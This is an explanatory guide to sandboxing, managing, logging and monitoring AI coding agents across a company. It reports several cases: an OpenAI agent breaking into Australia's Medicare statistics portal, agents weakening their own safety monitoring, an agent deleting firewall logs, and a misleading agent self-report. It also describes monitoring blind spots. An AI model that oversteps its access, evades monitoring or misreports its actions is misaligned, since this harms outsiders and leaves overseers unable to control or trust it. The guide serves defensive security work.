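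A command can fail for reasons unrelated to the sandbox. The third command also fails if somebody misspelled the file's name, and the second fails if the site is down. To rule out these causes, the engineer can first run both commands in an ordinary terminal, where they should succeed. The agent should also contact a permitted domain, to show that the sandbox isn't blocking everything. If the model itself refuses to print a key, the engineer still doesn't know whether the sandbox protects it.

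The team should repeat the tests in the mode the job will use, because a set-up that passes every test in Manual mode could still give the agent open network access in bypass mode. In bypass mode, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands contact domains outside the allowed list unless somebody has locked that list. It also lets the agent retry blocked commands outside the sandbox without asking, unless a setting or an ask rule prevents this.

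### Flaws in shipped products

Even a correctly configured product can have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of several in Claude Code, three of which let code run before the user had agreed to anything. Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a folder before working in it, but it was processing material from the folder before it asked. In the most direct case, it processed the project's settings, which can specify commands to run automatically, so a developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could have run the stranger's code.

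Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's agreement before it reads or runs a project's configuration. The company advises other developers to be as suspicious of opening a project as they are of a request from the internet. The test sequence above would not have found these flaws, because it starts after the user has accepted the folder and because Claude Code's automatic commands run outside the shell sandbox.

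A sandbox can also fail when a program outside it trusts files written inside it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on such escapes in July. Anthropic documents a similar gap in its sandbox runtime, which blocks changes to git hooks because git later runs them with the user's full access. On a Mac, the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the protected files only once, at launch, so it doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates or downloads later. Anthropic tells Linux users to review whatever an unattended session created.

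Anthropic found that the standard components in its products, including the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp, had been dependable. In its most consequential incident, the allowlist proxy it had written for Cowork failed by letting files leave through an approved domain. Its engineers concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". They explain that well-resourced attackers were testing gVisor and seccomp long before AI agents existed. The three flaws in Claude Code fit this pattern, since they were in Anthropic's own start-up process.

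This is one company's experience, and standard components still need security updates, but it suggests that a small team should spend its testing time on its own proxy rules, start-up scripts and sandbox exceptions. The team may well find a flaw in those, but is unlikely to find a new one in a hypervisor. It should also test the domains it allows, because Cowork's proxy would have passed a test that tried to reach an unlisted site. The agent could try to upload a dummy file to a permitted service, using an outside account created for the test. If the upload succeeds, a thief could take real files the same way.

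### Testing the work as well

A sandbox can pass every security test and still prevent the agent from finishing its jobs. Users are then likely to turn it off or exempt whole groups of commands from it.

To test for this, Betts and colleagues at Cursor first added the sandbox's limits to the description of the shell tool that the model receives. They ran a few common jobs by hand, looked for where the agent went wrong, revised the description and ran the jobs again. Then they compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor's internal benchmark, which showed that the agent tended to repeat blocked commands.

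The revised error messages named the limit responsible and sometimes recommended asking for more access. Betts and colleagues report that benchmark scores then improved "significantly", but give no figures. They didn't consider the benchmark sufficient, so they released the sandbox gradually and collected feedback from staff and customers. By the time they published their account, a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

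Clear messages prevent wasted calls to the model, but when they recommend asking for more access, someone has to review the extra requests. A team running a trial should count these requests as well as the finished jobs. If most requests are for the same folder or domain, the administrator can allow it and leave the rest of the sandbox unchanged.

Some failures produce misleading error messages. When Claude Code blocks a domain, it names the domain in the command's output. But most database clients ignore its proxy, so they can't connect even to a permitted host, and the error looks like an ordinary network fault. An agent could spend many calls trying to repair a connection that the sandbox will never allow. Results also differ between operating systems. With Claude Code's sandbox on, git can use SSH to reach a permitted server from Linux but not from a Mac. GitHub's command-line tool may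 also fail to verify secure connections on a Mac.

For the payment fix, the shop should have the agent install the packages, run the tests and push a trial branch on each kind of computer its engineers use. If a step fails, allowing access to another writable folder or domain is safer than exempting the command from the sandbox.

### When to repeat the tests

Convective recommends keeping the tests in a script and running them after every change, because an update to the agent can stop a rule from applying without warning. The script has to pass the commands to the agent, since running them directly in a terminal would bypass the sandbox.

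Claude Code's version history supports the advice. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after a user had disabled them in their own settings. Before version 2.1.284, the proxy would connect to a permitted hostname even if it resolved to an address on the user's own machine. Both updates made the sandbox stricter, but version 2.1.260 loosened it. Strict sandbox mode used to confine the commands that users typed into Claude Code themselves, and since that version it does so only in certain sessions.

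The shop should rerun the sequence after any update to the agent or operating system and any change to the settings. It can try each update on a few machines first, as GitHub advises for its managed settings. A new model is mainly a reason to repeat the work tests, because it may respond differently to a blocked command. The kernel will block the same write whichever model attempts it.

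## Running agents across a company

The shop has now tested the limits on a few engineers' computers. If it gives agents to every department, the IT team also has to know which agents are running, enforce the same minimum rules on every machine, and find out quickly when an agent has done damage, possibly to somebody else's systems.

### What worries IT and security departments

Employees can install agents without asking anyone, and an unapproved agent has the same access as the employee who started it. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise companies to keep a register of approved agents, compare it regularly with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent that isn't on it.

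A register won't stop an agent that uses the employee's saved logins, because the service it contacts can't tell the agent from the employee. The IT team also has to look for agent programs on employees' laptops. Many companies already have endpoint detection and response (EDR) software that could help, since it monitors the processes on company computers for signs of attack.

Shared logins also weaken audit trails, as NIST has warned. The agencies give a hypothetical example of how an attacker could exploit a trusted agent. A purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The company takes longer to notice the attack because these actions look like the trusted agent's usual work in the log.

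It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistake. The agencies give the example of a wrong payment that follows a chain of decisions by several agents, where the logs are too fragmented to show which agent caused the error. They want companies to have a written policy that names who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto with a simpler view: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for an engineer who checks each step, as this one does for sensitive jobs, but less fair to an employee whose agent runs overnight with settings the IT team chose.

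Security teams considering Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could not see inside it, because some of them need that visibility to meet compliance obligations. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions altogether, for both security and legal reasons.

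These accounts come from government agencies, a vendor and the vendor's customers. They show what the concerns are, but not how common each one is.

### Managed settings at OpenAI

Managed settings are rules that administrators set and users cannot override. OpenAI has published part of what it uses for its own staff, including these lines:

```
# requirements.toml
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]

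# config.toml
forced_login_method = "chatgpt"
forced_chatgpt_workspace_id = "<workspace-uuid>"
```

The first setting permits two sandbox modes, one in which Codex can only read files and one in which it can also change files in the project. OpenAI leaves out a third mode, which turns the sandbox off, so its employees can't start a session without the sandbox. An individual command can still run outside the sandbox if a rule allows it or a reviewer approves it.

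The other two settings enforce the company login. Without them, somebody could use a personal account on a company laptop, and the company's workspace would have no record of what the agent did.

Another of OpenAI's settings lets Codex write to the whole `~/development` folder without asking. This avoids prompts for engineers who work on several projects at once, but an agent fixing one project can then damage the others in the folder. A company that copies OpenAI's settings should decide whether the convenience is worth the risk.

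OpenAI distributes its rules through its own cloud service, through Apple's system for managing company Macs, and as files on each computer. The rules cover the Codex desktop app, the command-line program and the extension for code editors. OpenAI can therefore keep a common baseline while testing different settings for specific teams, user groups or environments.

OpenAI doesn't publish the settings for each team. At the shop, they might look like this:

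| Group | Sandbox mode | Network | When the agent needs more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and finance | Read-only | Off | It stops, and the employee asks the IT team |
| Engineers | Can write to the project | Package registry and the shop's code server | Auto-review decides routine requests, and a person decides on releases |
| Two engineers trying out a change | Can write to the project | The same, plus one new domain for two weeks | As for other engineers |

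The trial group lets the IT team find out what a new domain is used for before it permits that domain for everyone.

Whether employees can override a setting may depend on which file it is in. OpenAI says users can't override requirements, and it puts its list of sandbox modes in the requirements file. But it puts its published login and logging settings in the ordinary configuration file. A company that copies those settings should log in as a normal employee and try to change them.

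OpenAI also lets administrators restrict which reviewers can answer Codex's approval requests, for example to prevent employees from handing the decisions to Auto-review. Administrators can replace part of the reviewing model's policy with their own text, which takes precedence over anything an employee writes locally.

### Anthropic's controls and the Enterprise default

In Claude Code, an administrator can use `defaultMode` to set the mode everyone's sessions start in, and `disableAutoMode` to turn off auto mode. The company can also add to the list of actions that the classifier must never approve, even when an employee asks for them. For Claude Cowork, administrators can use the software that already manages the company's computers to list the folders employees may share with the agent. The shop could use this list to keep its payroll folder out of Cowork, whatever an employee selects.

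Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers when it became the default on other plans in August 2026, so that administrators could review it first. In October it said it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode the default for their organisations. However, recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode by default on every plan, so administrators shouldn't rely on the plan or the email to know which mode employees are in. They can avoid this uncertainty by setting `defaultMode` explicitly.

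Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February and later used managed settings to make auto mode their default. The agents connect to the company's main systems, including customer records in Salesforce and data in Snowflake. Garner encourages employees to spend about two hours a week automating their most repetitive work.

Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner, told Vorwerck that the classifier needed little adjustment. But he stopped it from approving messages to other people, such as emails, because he doesn't want Claude to speak for him. Magnussen said letting everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (automatic records of what the agents do) "would be very dangerous". He is more confident because Garner has these records and has standardised much of the work.

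Nuro and Gusto also combine auto mode with other limits. Nuro's engineers use deny rules for the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. Gusto sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts and restricts tools. By Gusto's own count, auto mode blocked an action in about 10% of sessions since mid-May.

Anthropic chose these customers and published their accounts to promote auto mode. Gusto's 10% figure shows that the classifier intervenes, but not how many of those blocks were justified or what it missed. None of the three companies reports how many incidents it had before and after the change. Their accounts are still useful because they show that even satisfied customers added deny rules, a proxy or logging. The Gusto engineer still checks every call by hand when he works on production systems.

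### What the logs need to record

An operating system can record that a process started, a file changed or a program tried to open a network connection. OpenAI points out that these records don't show a security team why the agent acted. The harness can provide much of that context, because the user's request, the model's tool calls and the approval decisions all pass through it.

| What an investigator wants to know | System logs | Agent logs |
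|---|---|---|
| What ran? | Each process, including those started by a script | The command the model requested |
| What did the user want? | Not recorded | The user's prompt |
| Who allowed it? | Only the account that ran it | The decision by the user, a rule or a reviewing model |
| What happened? | File changes and attempted connections | The output that the agent received |
| Did a network rule stop it? | Perhaps a failed connection | The proxy's decision to allow or deny |

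A company needs both agent logs and system logs. The agent log may contain only `npm ci`, while the system log also records the installation scripts that the command started. If the agent reports that it only ran tests but the system log shows a deleted folder, the mismatch is worth an alert. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend making such comparisons with several independent monitoring systems.

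Codex can export its logs using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending records between programs, so a company can collect them in the same system as its other security logs. OpenAI offers Codex logs to business and education customers through its compliance service. OpenAI's staff also use the logs to see which tools people use.

OpenAI's settings turn on logging of users' prompts. This makes investigations much easier, but it also makes the logs sensitive, because prompts and command output may contain passwords or customers' complaints. The shop should therefore limit who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them.

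Keeping all of the agents' logs isn't enough to explain an incident. The agencies warn that these logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured, and that an agent can act differently when given the same prompt twice. An investigator may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident, which is another reason to save the original tool calls and results.

### One alert, from the laptop to the security team

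OpenAI uses a second agent to help sort alerts about Codex. It describes the process in general terms, and an invented alert at the shop shows how it would work:

1. At 2.14 a.m., the EDR on an engineer's laptop reports that a process started by Codex tried to contact an unfamiliar domain. The alert names the process, the account and the destination. It could be an attack, or the agent could be looking for documentation.
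2. The triage agent looks up the Codex log for that session. The engineer had asked Codex to fix the payment errors and run the tests, and had not mentioned the domain.
3. The triage agent checks the tool calls, approvals, results and network decisions. Codex had run `npm ci` a few seconds earlier under an existing approval. The model never asked to contact the domain, and the proxy blocked the connection.
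4. The triage agent passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether this was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or something to escalate.

The team should escalate this case. The agent did what the engineer asked, but one of the packages probably contains a script that contacts a stranger's server, and other engineers may have installed that package too. The team might have blamed the agent if it had seen only the EDR alert, or taken the incident for a routine installation if it had seen only the Codex log.

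OpenAI doesn't report how many alerts its triage agent handles or how often the analysis is wrong. Letting an agent read these logs is also risky, because command output can contain text that an attacker planted. The shop's triage agent should be able to read logs but not close alerts or change settings, and a person should look at the original records before dismissing anything serious.

### What EDR misses inside a virtual machine

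EDR software on a laptop monitors the laptop's own processes, but it can't inspect commands running in a VM, which has its own kernel. If Claude runs fifty commands in Cowork's VM, the EDR shows only one busy hypervisor process. The isolation that protects the computer from Claude therefore also prevents the security software from monitoring what Claude does. Anthropic lists this among the risks it missed.

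Anthropic has so far responded by letting administrators retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges is not the same as live monitoring. EDR can raise an alert during an attack, and some products can stop a process or disconnect a computer. An administrator who collects a log the next morning can learn how a theft happened but is too late to stop it. The log also comes from the product under investigation, so the company can't use it as an independent check.

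Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop and local MCP servers out of the VM, so EDR should now be able to monitor them as ordinary processes. It still can't monitor the commands the agent runs.

A company that must have live monitoring has three options, each with a drawback. It can use an operating-system sandbox, where the agent's commands remain visible as processes on the laptop, but the isolation is weaker. It can build its own VM and install monitoring software inside, as long as the agent's account can't turn the software off. Or it can go without live monitoring inside the VM and reduce the risk by sharing only one folder and sending all network traffic through a company proxy that keeps its own live record. The last option is probably enough for the office staff at the shop, since most of them need only a few files. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to plan early for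 this discussion with security teams.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Services Australia website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research spending on medicine. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

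The agent exploited a flaw that let it run instructions on the server without logging in. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or passwords, deleted anything or left itself a way back in. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said there was no evidence of access to personal information, though investigations were still under way.

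| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre receives a report | 88 |
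| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator find out | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese describes the breach at a press conference | 97 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach. It found the breach while reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, so it had kept the records but had not raised an alarm at the time. Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if a leading AI company can't spot this in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring. The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary company has far fewer sessions to watch, though it also has fewer people to watch them.

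OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which was much too long. It sent the email at 2.42 a.m. to the wrong address, one that the agency uses for security tips from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the following afternoon. The email itself was fairly good. It described what the agent had done, what OpenAI had found no sign of, and how to get further evidence.

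The Australian prime minister's department (PM&C) called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate" in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. It also found that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to identify a new kind of incident like this one. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they were slow to consider its wider implications.

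OpenAI apologised and announced an Australian task force (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). The government ordered its departments to review outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026). In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise AI companies that fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

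An agent with a shell and an open network connection could damage an outsider's system, and this risk isn't limited to the few companies that run experimental models without the usual safeguards. An allowlist reduces the risk by restricting the agent to approved domains. An outsider's agent could also damage the company's own systems, so the company should know who reads its inbox for security reports.

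### Preparing for an incident

A company should decide how it will respond to an incident before one happens. It first needs a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate a similar danger with an agent that installs security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

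The agencies recommend running agents without write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. This takes some care on laptops. In OpenAI's published example, Codex first sends its records to a program on the same computer. The shop should run that program under an account that neither the engineer nor the agent controls, and have it forward each record immediately to a separate server. The server should raise an alert if records stop arriving while the agent is still working.

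**Revoking access.** Ending a session doesn't cancel a key the agent has copied or sent somewhere. The company needs a list of everything each agent can log in to, including tools connected through MCP, and somebody on duty who can cancel those logins. Cancelling them is easier if each agent has its own credentials. If ten agents share one key, the company has to stop all ten to stop one. The agencies also warn against sharing keys for security reasons, and suggest rules that automatically reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Revocation would usually come too late to stop a deletion as fast as the one at PocketOS, but it could prevent further deletions.

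Tested backups can restore the data, but the agent may also need cleaning. Anthropic warns that more and more of an agent's context persists between sessions, in memory, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of scheduled jobs. If an attacker's text gets into any of these, the agent loads it again each time it starts, so restoring the database and restarting the same agent could repeat the damage. The shop should keep earlier versions of the agent's instructions and memory, save the current ones as evidence, and restart from a version that predates the incident.

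**Notifying people.** The Medicare case suggests some practical rules. The shop should phone a named contact or the national cyber security agency as well as send an email, and ask them to confirm that somebody has read it. It shouldn't wait until it understands everything, since the system's owner may be able to fix the flaw in the meantime. An early notice can state what the agent did, when it happened, what the shop still doesn't know and whom to call. If customers' data may have left the company, privacy laws and contracts may set a deadline, so the shop should look those up in advance.

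The Replit incident is a reason for investigators not to rely on an agent's own account of what it did. A log on a separate server is better evidence.

### What official guidance asks for

Australia co-wrote its advice on agents with two American agencies, CISA and the National Security Agency, as well as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the cyber security centres of Canada and New Zealand. Their names add authority, but the Australian, CISA and British citations that often appear together refer to the same document and should not be counted as three separate opinions.

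The six agencies treat an agent as an IT system and say a company should apply its existing security practices to it. They advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and extending an agent's freedom gradually. They also suggest asking whether a company could simplify or drop a repetitive task instead of giving it to an agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* summarises similar, separate advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, which says that agents used for cyber defence should gain autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature.

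Current products meet some of the agencies' requests better than others:

| What the agencies want | What the products offer |
|---|---|
| Live monitoring of agents | Codex exports detailed logs. Claude Cowork's administrators can retrieve event logs only afterwards |
| Logs that the agent can't change | The company has to arrange this itself |
| A person's approval before any high-impact action | Auto mode and Auto-review let a model approve some of these, unless the company adds its own rules |
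| A separate identity and keys for each agent | Agents on a laptop normally use the employee's account |
| A central check of the agent's rights at every request | The harness on the laptop checks most of its own rules |
| A way to reverse what the agent did | Claude Code can restore files it edited, but not remote databases |

The agencies' request for human approval is the hardest to assess. They say that actions such as resetting a system, deleting critical records and sending data out over the network should need approval. Taken literally, the last example would require approval for almost every package installation, which would quickly lead to approval fatigue. Elsewhere the agencies suggest that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a person also approves the most serious ones. This division is more realistic, and the shop's rules for the payment fix already come close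 to it.

The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations and doesn't rank them. They range from ordinary good practice, such as giving an agent only the rights it needs, to measures beyond most small IT teams, such as having each agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. The guidance concentrates on detecting, containing and recovering from the compromise of a company's own agent, and sets no deadline for telling outsiders about harm. The agencies published it in May 2026, a month before the Medicare breach, and PM&C has since recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with time limits.

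The agencies' broadest advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Many companies already use them for more than that. Garner Health gives every employee agents connected to its main business systems, and Anthropic routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Neither company has published evidence that would let an outsider judge whether its controls make up for the extra risk. A company that does the same should at least record why it departed from the official advice, who accepted the risk and what result would make it withdraw access.
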